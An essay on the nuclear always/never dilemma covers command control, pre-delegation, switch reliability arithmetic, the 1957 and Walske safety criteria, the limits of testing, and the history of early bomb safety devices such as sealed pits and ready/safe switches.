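# The always/never dilemma: nuclear readiness, weapon safety and the parallel with AI developers

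## What the always/never requirement is

A government with nuclear weapons wants them always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to detonate or launch otherwise. This creates the always/never dilemma in weapon design and command, because many steps that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. For example, an extra switch that keeps a bomb from exploding in a burning aircraft might stick and prevent the bomb from working when its use is ordered. The political scientist Peter Feaver set out the dilemma under this name in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over the American arsenal.

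Both demands come from deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with unbearable damage. The threat works only if an enemy believes that retaliation would follow even a surprise attack that killed leaders and wrecked communications. An enemy who thinks a fast first strike would prevent retaliation may be tempted to launch one. But a weapon that could fire by itself endangers its owner's own towns and could start the war it is meant to prevent. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online journal of security policy, describes the debate as one between political control and guaranteed retaliation.

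The US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters states that a weapon "must always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and must not detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. That wording covers a single weapon. For a whole force, the always requirement is wider, because weapons must be available as well as work. They must survive an attack, the order must get through, and the crew must carry it out. The never requirement rules out any detonation or launch by accident, by mistake or without authority.

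Feaver later added a third demand, civilian control far tighter than conventional weapons need. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, which he wrote with the cyber-security researcher Kenneth Geers, calls the result a trilemma. The paper is about pre-delegation, a president's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach him. Pre-delegation shows how the three demands conflict. It exists for the case in which every link to the president has failed, so the commander must already hold everything that a valid launch order requires. He could therefore also make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below him. Pre-delegation helps meet the always requirement, but it makes the never requirement and civilian control depend on the commander's integrity.

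Scott Sagan, a political scientist who searched the American record for near-accidents, wrote in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in Milan's blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Political leaders wanted forces that could destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any hour, whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. While doing all this, the military was never to have a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan concludes that the commands did worse than people knew at the time but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blames the shortfall on "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not incompetence.

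Sagan and Feaver make different claims, though writers often conflate them. Sagan argues that no organization can do something this dangerous for decades without error. Feaver argues that reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other. Sagan's claim could be true even if Feaver's is false. For example, a better switch might reduce both kinds of failure without eliminating either.

### Positive and negative control

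John Steinbruner, a political scientist at Yale and later at the Brookings Institution, saw the conflict well before it had a name. Analysts in the 1970s judged the stability of the nuclear balance largely by whether each side's missiles could survive an attack. Steinbruner (1978), in *National Security and the Concept of Strategic Stability*, objected that this left out command systems, perhaps the most sensitive part of the balance. He found that the requirements for stable command contradicted the standard advice, and he doubted any recommendation about forces until someone had worked out a reasonable trade-off between the two.

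Eight years later, in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) described the conflict as one between negative and positive control. Negative control is the prevention of any unauthorized use of even one weapon. Positive control is the assurance that an authorization can reach the forces and that they will carry it out. Negative control dominates in peacetime. But a military that kept its peacetime procedures in a severe crisis would risk decisive defeat, because an enemy could destroy the central authorities who had to authorize any use of the weapons. Steinbruner estimated that such an attack would take between 1 and 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal, and that 1 percent would probably be enough.

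A crisis therefore shifts the balance toward positive control. Formal alert procedures govern part of the shift, but Steinbruner argued that the rest happens spontaneously because operations are too complex and dispersed to direct from the center. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy conducted extensive operations against Soviet submarines under its own rules of engagement, and the White House committee trying to manage the crisis did not know of them in advance.

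Others shared his worry about command. The Nautilus Institute's *What do we want from the nuclear command and control system* lists the main Cold War works on the subject: a 1983 book by Paul Bracken, a 1985 book by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and a large 1987 volume whose lead editor, Ashton Carter, later became Secretary of Defense. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Bracken's central warning was that leaders might find it technically impossible to limit a nuclear war, or even a nuclear alert, once it had begun.

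Scholars and the Department of Defense use "positive control" differently, which can confuse readers. For scholars, positive control serves the always requirement and negative control serves the never requirement. The Department writes that weapons must be "safe, secure, and under positive control", which treats positive control as a precaution. Steinbruner had already noted that the military did not use "negative control" in his sense.

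In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), the political scientist Vipin Narang (2019) ties the scholars' terms to what happens when the leader falls silent. A force that favors negative control fails safe, meaning nobody can fire without word from the center. A force that favors positive control fails deadly, because the people who hold the weapons can still use them. For a government under attack, failing safe may amount to failing impotent. Narang adds that every nuclear state must hand over the ability to fire at some point, and that states differ mainly in when they do it.

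### Two errors, and a third that looks like success

Two questions sort the possible outcomes: did a legitimate authority order use, and did the weapon fire?

| | The weapon fires | The weapon does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate authority has ordered use | Intended result | Always error: a dud, a weapon lost to enemy attack, or an order that did not arrive |
| No legitimate authority has ordered use | Never error: accidental detonation or unauthorized use | Intended result, and the ordinary state of every weapon |

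Almost all experience falls in the bottom row. Feaver and Geers observe that, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US military has always prepared for nuclear war without fighting one. An always error can therefore hardly appear in the daily record, so engineers and officers have to infer its likelihood from tests and exercises, whereas crashes and fires leave wreckage that investigators can examine. People who argue for readiness and people who argue for safety therefore often rely on different kinds of evidence, which may be one reason they have found it hard to persuade each other.

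The never error has two separate causes. One is accidental detonation, which can follow an aircraft fire, a lightning strike or a short circuit. The other is unauthorized use, in which someone deliberately sets off the weapon without the right to give the order. Protection against accidents is mostly built into the weapon, in switches and explosives that withstand heat and shock. Governments guard against unauthorized use with guards, coded locks and rules that require two people to act together. Both kinds of protection are needed, because a lock does little about a fire and a fireproof switch will not stop a crew that knows the proper sequence.

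American regulations treat accidents and unauthorized use separately. The first of the Department of Defense's four official standards requires measures to prevent a nuclear yield from a weapon that is in an accident or that a crew has jettisoned. A U.S. Air Force text gives the other three: one requires measures against deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders, one requires measures against doing any of these inadvertently, and one requires adequate security. Three disciplines grew up around such tasks at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories: safety, security and use control (Stevens, 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*).

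None of the four standards covers a president who gives a valid order because he wrongly believes that an attack is under way. The table puts this case at the top left, among the intended results, because the order is genuine, the crew obeys and the weapon works. The outcome is still a nuclear war that nobody had reason to start. A second commentary in War on the Rocks describes two false alarms, one caused by a wrongly installed training tape and the other by the failure of a 46-cent computer chip. Each led to a call that woke a senior American official with news of some 200 incoming Soviet missiles. Blair (2018) warned that a president could be pushed into hastily ordering "retaliation" after a false alarm. Locks and fireproof switches cannot prevent this. Better sensors and more time to check them would help, but a force built to fire quickly leaves very little time. The same commentary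 cautions that training crews to expect a surprise attack could tilt release procedures further toward "always".

### What is inside a warhead

The basic design of a nuclear warhead is simple. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, list its contents as detonators, chemical explosive and special nuclear material (plutonium or enriched uranium), all controlled by arming, fuzing, firing and safety systems. Before use, the nuclear core is subcritical, meaning that it cannot sustain a growing chain reaction. When the high explosive around the core goes off evenly on all sides, it squeezes the core until it becomes supercritical and the chain reaction grows uncontrollably. Engineers call this an implosion weapon, and a tutorial from Sandia National Laboratories illustrates the process with before-and-after drawings.

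A nuclear weapon needs several signals to detonate as intended. The Department of Defense defines arming as readying a weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system. The fuze determines when that happens, for instance at a set height above the ground. The firing system then sends a burst of electricity to the detonators. A break anywhere in this chain can produce a dud, while an accidental nuclear detonation requires a stray source of energy to complete the chain or bypass it. In a less severe accident, the high explosive goes off unevenly and gives no nuclear yield, but the conventional blast scatters plutonium.

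The warhead travels on a delivery vehicle, which the Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) defines as the part of the system that provides the means of delivery, such as an air-launched cruise missile. Launch and detonation are therefore separate events. A missile could leave its silo without orders and its warhead might not arm, while a warhead could in principle explode in a storage bunker with no missile nearby. The never requirement forbids both the unordered launch and the explosion in storage, and designers can put barriers in the vehicle, the warhead or both.

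### Who builds the weapons and who holds them

In the United States, the institutions that design nuclear weapons are separate from those that stand ready to use them. From 1946 to 1992 Strategic Air Command, a part of the Air Force, ran the long-range bombers and later the land-based intercontinental missiles, and its crews bore much of the duty of being ready at all hours. Three laboratories did the design work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore designed the "physics packages", the explosive and nuclear heart of each weapon, and Sandia National Laboratories' *History Highlights Fact Sheet* describes Sandia's original task as turning those packages into weapons that the military could deploy. Sandia is therefore responsible for most of the switches and locks that matter to the dilemma.

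The laboratories answered to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress abolished it in the mid-1970s, and its weapons work passed to a short-lived successor and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. The division of labor continued after the reorganization. A Department of Energy order on weapon safety cites both the Commission's old agreement with the Department of Defense and a later memorandum between the two departments.

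Sandia National Laboratories' documentary *Always/Never*, by the staff filmmaker Dan Curry, covers the years 1945 to 1991. It features 42 people, including two former Secretaries of Defense, critics such as Sagan and Blair, and more than a dozen Sandia designers and engineers, many of whom were speaking publicly for the first time.

The film is also an institution's account of its own achievements. William Burr, who edited the National Security Archive's online release of the film, rates it well above ordinary promotion but lists substantial gaps. The producers avoided anything they thought was classified, which limited the accidents they could discuss. In *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Burr (2014) notes that the film passes over launch on warning (firing missiles on a report of attack, before the enemy's warheads land) and the safety of land-based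 missiles. It also plays down the hostility that some Pentagon officials showed when Sandia engineers warned them about the stockpile. Most of Blair's interview was cut. Blair disputed the balance that the title implies, telling Burr that for the most destructive parts of the force, practice had leaned "much more strongly toward always". The film is therefore better evidence of how safety devices work than of how readily commanders accepted them.

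### A dilemma or a trade-off?

The two requirements are logically compatible. Narang describes an ideal arrangement that would fully satisfy both, in which the highest political authority enables use at the moment of decision and the weapon is unusable at all other times. The requirements conflict in practice because parts and people are imperfect. Switches stick, and an enemy can cut communications between a leader and the weapons. Any barrier that blocks a wrongful firing will sometimes block a rightful one.

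How often the always and never requirements conflict depends on the barrier, and engineers can improve barriers. A government that has not yet installed the best available design may be able to better meet both requirements at once. Money can also help by paying for a second radio link or for sensors less prone to false alarms. But Feaver and Geers argue that hardening communications against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, even if engineers knew how to do it, whereas pre-delegation costs almost nothing. However, Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, contends that states whose lower-level commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a greater risk of unintended escalation, even if neither side crosses an established red line.

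Always and never may form a true dilemma, in which every gain for one requirement weakens the other, or a trade-off that better design and more money can ease. Which it is may depend on whether the case is a switch inside a warhead, a bomber on the runway or a president with a few minutes to decide.

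## The arithmetic of reliability and safety

Two probabilities describe how well a single switch inside a warhead meets the always and never requirements: r, the probability that it closes when a crew commands it, and q, the probability that it closes wrongly in an accident. If r is 0.999 and q is 0.001, the switch fails to close on one command in a thousand and closes wrongly in one accident in a thousand.

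A designer can add a second switch in series, further along the same wire, so that current passes only if both close. If the switches fail independently, their probabilities multiply, so a chain of n switches closes on command with probability rⁿ and closes wrongly with probability qⁿ. For two switches, these come to 0.998 and one in a million. The second switch makes a wrongful closing a thousand times rarer but doubles the chance of a dud, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The US Army objected to the higher chance of duds in the late 1950s, when Sandia engineers wanted an extra sensing switch in missile warheads, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver.

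Switches in parallel sit on separate wires, and current passes if any one of them closes. A circuit with m parallel paths fails to close on command only if every path fails, so it works with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. It closes wrongly if any path does, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. With r = 0.999 and a small q, using two paths instead of one cuts the chance of a dud from one in a thousand to one in a million but nearly doubles the chance of a wrongful closing.

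Each arrangement helps one requirement at the expense of the other, but combining them can help both. With two parallel chains of two switches each, the weapon is a dud only if both chains fail to close on command, which happens about four times in a million. In about two accidents in a million, at least one chain closes wrongly.

| Arrangement | Switches | Closes on command | Closes wrongly in an accident |
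|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two in series | 2 | 0.998 | 1 in a million |
| Two in parallel | 2 | 0.999999 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Two parallel chains of two | 4 | 0.999996 | 2 in a million |

The four-switch circuit is 250 times less likely than the single switch to cause a dud and 500 times less likely to cause an accident. Moore and Shannon (1956) showed in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* that, in general, enough unreliable relays, properly arranged, make a reliable circuit. In principle, then, a designer does not have to trade always against never. But four switches cost more than one, weigh more and take up more room in a warhead that has little to spare, and technicians must inspect all of them. The arithmetic also assumes that the switches fail independently, which is hard to guarantee.

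### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose one accident in 10,000 produces a fire or short circuit that closes both switches of a series pair at once. The total risk is then one in 10,000 plus one in a million, about a hundred times the risk found by multiplying the two switches' failure probabilities. A third switch exposed to the same hazard would hardly help, because it would cut the independent risk to one in a billion but leave the shared risk at one in 10,000.

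A shared cause can defeat several safeguards at once. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too large to handle, shut down and passed control to a backup. The backup was identical, so it made the same error and shut down milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. On a Lockheed airliner, one maintenance team checked all three engines and left the same seals out of each. Something similar happened to a nuclear weapon in 1961, when a bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the breakup and fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs.

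A part can also fail unnoticed while it sits idle. If one switch in a series pair has already stuck closed, the pair's chance of failure is one in a thousand, although its documentation still lists one in a million.

The usual remedy is to make the redundant parts different from each other, so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a report for the House Armed Services Committee, describes how American designers did this with strong links, which are switches built to stay safe when damaged. Each link has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing over a very broad range of accidents, so a weapon needs two to reach one in a million. One can be switched on only by a code that an operator enters, and the other only by the motion of a proper flight.

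*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) extends the calculation to three switches. In ordinary storage, all three protect the weapon, which gives a failure probability of one in a billion. For accidents, designers assume that damage has disabled one switch, and the other two still give a probability of one in a million.

Downer doubts that anyone can fully justify such multiplication. In experiments, deliberately different designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than true independence would predict. Designers who share a profession tend to think alike, and parts in the same machine face the same heat and shaking. An engineer would therefore need to measure how independent two parts are, and no simple test does that.

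### The 1950s studies of acceptable risk

Designers also needed to know how small q had to be. In 1955, an Army office tried to work this out from the major American disasters of the previous 50 years. It assigned each disaster an equivalent nuclear yield based on deaths and property damage, then plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred. The office reasoned that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate.

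The main public evidence for this study is a later paper by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it for his 2013 book *Command and Control*. Schlosser wrote that the Army would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions as often as equally destructive natural disasters, a comparison his book made famous. He gave limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. Martin Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* traces both numbers to the 1957 paper. The first applies to weapons of more than 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT) and the second to weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons.

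The numbers are right, but Schlosser describes them incorrectly. Both are peacetime limits, which the Army had set at about a tenth of the disaster rate. Only its wartime limits equalled the full disaster rate.

Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, also tried to reconstruct the method. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb with a tenth of the yield destroys about 4.6 times less area. The acceptable rates rise by about that factor from one yield class to the next, though unevenly enough that Hellman suspected careless work. The starting point puzzled him more. Assuming that natural disasters killed about 500 Americans a year and that the Army allowed as many deaths from accidents, he found that a single explosion above 10 megatons would have to kill 50 million people, a figure he called ridiculously high. With the peacetime limit at a tenth of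 the disaster rate, the implied toll falls to 5 million, which is less absurd, but the calculation still depends on Hellman's guess about the method.

The Special Weapons Project's analysts themselves had doubts about the comparison. They wrote that people treat an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, but would blame the military and the scientists for a nuclear accident. An accidental explosion might also look like an attack and set off retaliation.

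The analysts used the Army's figures anyway, because they had found no other study that offered a logical basis. The Army's limits covered all the weapons in a yield class together. To get a limit for each weapon, they multiplied the yearly rate by an assumed service life of ten years and divided by the expected number of weapons. They recommended a design goal of less than 1 in 10 million per weapon over its life, from all causes, including human error and sabotage.

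The always requirement also affected the calculation. If meeting the goal would make a weapon "militarily unusable", designers could fall back on looser limits. For a weapon on a launcher or loaded aboard an aircraft, these were 1 in 50,000 for yields above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 for smaller yields. The analysts thought that taking safety to extremes would certainly reduce reliability, and they doubted that the armed services would accept any further reduction.

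Weaver also repeats Schlosser's claim that, for weapons loaded onto planes, the chance of an accidental explosion in a decade was one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 percent for an atomic bomb. In the 1957 paper, analysts calculated what would follow if they applied the disaster rate to weapons kept ready for use. An explosion within a decade was nearly certain only for weapons below one kiloton. For megaton weapons, the chance was about 1 percent or less, rather than one in five. The analysts found the result for small weapons too dangerous and tightened the limit, which raised the chance of a decade without such an explosion to 95 percent.

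All these figures were ceilings on acceptable risk, so they are little guide to how likely an explosion really was. Even after the analysts tightened them, the ceilings were high, allowing a 22 percent chance of at least one accidental explosion in ten years among weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons. The paper was not policy, and the command that issued it said it was publishing the work only to stimulate ideas.

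Some military specifications already put numbers on both errors. One proposal for a high-yield bomb, which the paper quotes, allowed one dud in 200 from faults in arming and fuzing but only one detonation in 50,000 without the proper signals, making it 250 times stricter about the never error. The balance could change during a missile's flight. Once the missile was far enough away that an early detonation would no longer endanger anyone on their own side, the analysts wanted to count such a detonation simply as a dud.

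### The Walske criteria

By the late 1960s, as Weaver describes, "one in a million" could mean several things. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened and asked how likely a nuclear yield was. Others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or the whole stockpile, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

The same risk figure could describe very different levels of safety, depending on how it is calculated. Suppose that a weapon has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in a serious accident, and that its switch fails in one such accident in a thousand. The overall risk is then one in a million. An agency that counted only the switch's failure rate in an accident would need a switch a thousand times better to report the same figure. The size of the stockpile also matters, since a risk of one in a million per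 weapon per year becomes one in a hundred per year for 10,000 weapons.

Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee to the Atomic Energy Commission, settled the matter in a letter of March 14, 1968. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces its limits on premature nuclear detonation from component malfunctions:

- In normal environments, such as storage and routine handling, no more than one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
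- In abnormal environments, such as a crash or fire, no more than one in a million per weapon exposure or accident.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the first step toward detonation. On a missile, the signal could be the acceleration of launch. Walske allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that a bomb would detonate after the signal and endanger the aircraft delivering it. He also set a limit of one in a million on the chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT if the high explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a crash.

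The second limit removed the main ambiguity because it assumes the accident has already happened, so nobody could meet it by arguing that crashes were rare. The definitions also eased the conflict between always and never. The weapon has to keep its full reliability in a normal environment, but in an abnormal one it only has to stay safe. A designer may therefore let an accident ruin the weapon, and can even include parts designed to fail in one.

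However, the criteria cover only component malfunctions. The 1957 analysts had guessed, on very little evidence, that these would cause about a tenth as many premature detonations as human error. If that guess was even roughly right, a weapon could meet Walske's limits even though they didn't cover most of the danger.

Limiting the chance of a nuclear detonation to one in a thousand per accident was not enough, because there were many accidents. The Department of Defense lists 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried that risk, the chance of at least one detonation would have been 1 − 0.999³², or about 3 percent. At one in a million per accident, it would have been about 3 in 100,000.

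The sum is only a rough guide because the accidents differed. Wolfgang notes that several involved bombs without their nuclear core in place, which could not have produced a nuclear yield. Others exposed several complete weapons at once, such as the four aboard a bomber that collided with its refueling tanker over Spain in 1966.

### What tests can show

To show with 95 percent confidence that something fails less often than once in N trials, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure. Showing a rate below one dud in 200 takes about 600 trials. One in a thousand takes 3,000, one in a million takes three million, and Walske's one in a billion would take three billion.

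Ease of testing is another reason to use two modest switches instead of one extremely reliable one. Wolfgang writes that a single device rated at one in a million would be almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up far more parts than the factories would ever make for the weapons. Two devices rated at one in a thousand need about 3,000 trials each. But multiplying their failure rates assumes that they fail independently, and checking that assumption means testing the pair together for joint failures. Downer points out that this brings back the testing limit the two-part design was supposed to avoid.

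Trials also cover only the conditions that testers think of. In 1964, a bomber had an accident on an icy runway and burned, exposing its weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

The accident record does not settle the question either. Even if all 32 accidents had been fair tests of complete weapons, the absence of a nuclear detonation would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 9 percent per accident. The true risk could still be tens of thousands of times higher than Walske's standard allows.

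Drell and colleagues acknowledged in 1990 that it remained "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that weapons had met limits such as one in a million. Engineers have to rely on analysis instead, and its conclusions can change. Faster computers had just let the laboratories model explosions in three dimensions, which showed that the older two-dimensional models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. The panel advised the government to find the largest sources of danger, look for technology that removes them, and collect the data that a credible analysis needs.

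Reliability has a much better factual basis. Peter Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines the testing rules of US Strategic Command, which plans American nuclear operations. The rules are in a 2020 instruction that his institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction defines weapon system reliability as the probability that a warhead will detonate at its intended target under mission conditions, leaving aside enemy action. The armed services first test a new weapon to establish a reference figure for its reliability. They must then test enough each year to detect a given decline in reliability from the year before. Separate databases for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and bombs list the results in order, with reasons for each failure.

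The rules also cover the radio links that aircraft would use to launch land-based missiles. Testers rate a link green at 99 percent connectivity and red below 96 percent.

A commander can therefore cite a measured reliability figure, whereas an engineer who wants another switch can cite only a calculated gain in safety. But the reliability lost by adding one good switch may also be hard to measure, because detecting a fall from 0.999 to 0.998 would take thousands of trials. That many trials are practical for switches on a bench but not for missile flights.

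The measured figures also leave out much of what the always requirement demands, because tests can establish how reliable the hardware is in peacetime but not whether the whole force would work in a war. The services separately estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, but Strategic Command does not include this in weapon reliability. In a hypothetical example from Hayes, a missile works with probability 0.90 and its crew receives and acts on the order with probability 0.85, so the chance of both is only 0.765. He also cites Ashton Carter's 1987 argument that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to communications during a nuclear attack, because links would fail and recover as the attack went on. Hayes fears that the neat percentages give commanders false confidence.

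### When extra protection adds danger

The switch model treats an extra part as harmless except when it sticks or closes wrongly. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that backups can create new dangers. He was writing about proposals, made after the September 11 attacks, to post more guards at nuclear facilities. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes Sagan's three mechanisms. An added part can bring down the whole system, as when a new guard turns out to be working for terrorists. People may make less effort because they expect someone else to act. Extra protection can also make people feel safe enough to take greater risks.

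Aircraft engines illustrate the first mechanism. Downer imagines a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane, either to an explosion or because both engines stop, is about 2.8 percent. With four engines, the chance that all of them stop is almost zero, but more engines can explode, so the total risk rises to about 3.9 percent. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but Boeing used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

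Safety equipment has also caused accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that builders had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. In his earlier work on nuclear forces, Sagan found that false indications from warning and backup systems had come close to triggering war.

The strength of these effects is disputed. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that Sagan's figures for guards who shirk depend on an arbitrary assumption. Sagan started with a guard who is 75 percent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness with each new recruit, so a force of six was useless. If each recruit instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value, the force's effectiveness never falls to zero. If the reduction is only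 5 percent, the force soon becomes almost fully effective as it grows. Bunn added that a larger force can require guards to work in pairs and can better survive one traitor. He found no public data on how guards' effectiveness actually changes as a force grows, and proposed using results from mock attacks. His argument is a strong reply to Sagan's numbers, but it does not refute the mechanisms Sagan described.

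Ghaffarzadegan put the three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a guard force. Insider threats made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made the fall worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to an insider. The simulation assumed that managers kept hiring guards while their capacity to supervise them stayed fixed, an assumption that favors Sagan's conclusion.

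Another reply is that safety does not depend on backups. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) respond to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. They agree with him that redundancy can be dangerous but object that he considered no other engineering remedy. They argue that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that removing the hazard or simplifying the design is often better. Early American bombs removed the hazard by keeping the nuclear core outside the weapon until shortly before use. While the core was out, no switch failure could cause a nuclear explosion.

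## Sealed weapons and the failures of early safety devices

Crews kept the removable core of an early bomb, called the capsule, in a container known as a birdcage. Wolfgang explains that they usually inserted the capsule into the bomb after takeoff, while it was in the bomb bay, so a crash before then could not produce a nuclear yield.

Crews also left the batteries out until they were getting a weapon ready for a strike, according to Stevens, who prepared nuclear weapons for the US Army in 1952 and 1953 before he joined Sandia. Until then the weapon's circuits had no power, so nobody treated them as a peacetime danger. His last step in preparing a weapon was to insert the capsule and replace a green plug marked SAFE with a red one marked ARM.

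Even with the core removed, the conventional explosive could kill the people handling the weapon. In one Army training session, a tester showed that battery power had reached the circuits too early. The technician pulled out the ARM plug to make the weapon safe, but this fired the detonators. The training weapon contained no live explosive. Stevens writes that on a real weapon, the same action would have set off hundreds of pounds of explosive and killed the crew.

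From 1952, a motor-driven screw inside some bombs could push the capsule into place, so the crew did not have to do it by hand. But Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that once the capsule was aboard, an accident could assemble the weapon by running the motor or crushing the parts together.

### Why the armed services wanted sealed weapons

In the late 1940s, preparing a bomb for a strike took many hours of complicated work. Planners could accept this because they expected ample warning of a war, according to *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation and the other two weapons laboratories. Better Soviet delivery systems then cut the warning time, and the armed services wanted weapons that crews could use within minutes.

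A sealed-pit weapon leaves the factory with its nuclear material already inside, so nobody has to insert it later. It also needs much less of that material. Missiles practically required the new design, because engineers had no realistic way to insert a capsule of nuclear material into a warhead in flight.

The services also wanted sealed weapons because they would need less upkeep. The stockpile was growing fast, and the services were struggling to find enough trained people, test equipment and buildings to maintain it. Their goal was what engineers called a "wooden bomb", which would need no more care than a piece of wood. The thermal battery made this possible. It holds dry chemicals that produce no current until an electrical pulse heats them, so it can sit inside a weapon for years.

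The first sealed-pit weapons entered production around the start of 1957. The core now sat permanently inside the explosive and the batteries permanently beside the circuits, where previously they had been kept separate. According to Donnell, the early nuclear assemblies also had no protective features of their own. Because the plutonium was always in the weapon, an explosion in a crash was much more likely to scatter it.

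However, the removable core had protected people only while a weapon was not ready for use. A bomb that had to be usable within minutes needed its core close by, which removed most of the benefit of storing them separately. Many of these older weapons were still in service in 1961, and Sandia Corporation judged them less safe than the new sealed ones when both were on alert. The demand for readiness would therefore have taken away much of this safety even if designers had never sealed a weapon.

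Donald Quarles, a former president of Sandia who had become Secretary of the Air Force, worried about the change early on. His concern led to a board of military officers that examined 14 sealed-pit projects in early 1957 and made 18 recommendations in under two months. Some people at Sandia accused the board of nit-picking and "incredible what-iffing", but Stevens reports that the laboratory acted on the findings.

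### The ready/safe switch

With the core and batteries permanently installed, designers relied on switches to keep power from the detonators. The main one was the ready/safe switch, which held open the circuit between the batteries and the parts that arm and fire the weapon. To close it, the crew sent 28 volts of direct current from the aircraft to a small electric motor that turned the contacts.

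The motor responded to 28 volts from any source. As Weaver notes, a short circuit or a loose wire in a damaged aircraft could supply that voltage, and the same damage could then energize the firing circuit. Crew members could also close the switch by bumping the cockpit control or playing with it out of boredom. On the first standard control box, arming a bomb took only two simple switch movements. Sandia designed a better box, but the armed services at first declined to pay for it. Strategic Air Command began installing it in 1958 and a year later added a separate control, nicknamed the war-peace switch, that a second crew member had to operate.

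These controls could not stop current that bypassed them. In 1962, technicians unloaded four bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base and found the ready/safe switches of all four in the armed position. A Sandia engineer, Paul Souder, spent months tracing the cause to a loose nut in a junction box. The nut had connected an arming line to an obsolete heating circuit, so current reached the bombs without passing through the crew's control box. The Department of Defense did not count the event as an accident.

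According to Donnell, Sandia counted 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error, a little more than one a year. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many thousands of switches were in service and for how long. A closed switch did not set off a weapon by itself, since other parts still had to operate, but it meant that a weapon could already be missing one of its barriers when an accident began.

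Sandia's designers had disagreed about how many such switches a bomb needed. In 1955 Don Cotter, who led one bomb project, wanted two. One would block the low-voltage power that starts the arming sequence, and the other would block the high-voltage power that charges the firing circuit. Lee Hollingsworth, who led two other projects, wanted only the low-voltage switch. They reached a standoff, and both designs went into the stockpile.

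Deadlines also limited what designers could do. When Del Olson, a Sandia engineer, reported a recurring fault in a high-voltage safety switch, a vice president told him that a delay was unacceptable. Stevens took this to mean that management would accept some loss of safety to stay on schedule. Olson and his colleagues fixed the fault in time.

### Sensors of acceleration and pressure

Designers also wanted a barrier that nobody in the cockpit could remove by mistake, so they added environmental sensing devices. These are switches that close only when they detect conditions the weapon should meet on its way to a target. Some respond to acceleration, such as that of a rocket launch, and others to air pressure, which rises as a bomb falls.

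Stevens helped put the first of these into a missile warhead, the W49. In early 1958 its designers considered it safe without them, because it could not fire until it received two separate 28-volt signals, which the missile would send only in flight. An Air Force safety group disagreed, writing that anyone who knew the circuits and had a little equipment and time could detonate the warhead, and that guards were the main protection. Bob Peurifoy, Stevens's supervisor, did not want to depend on guards, so he had Stevens add two acceleration switches to the arming circuit.

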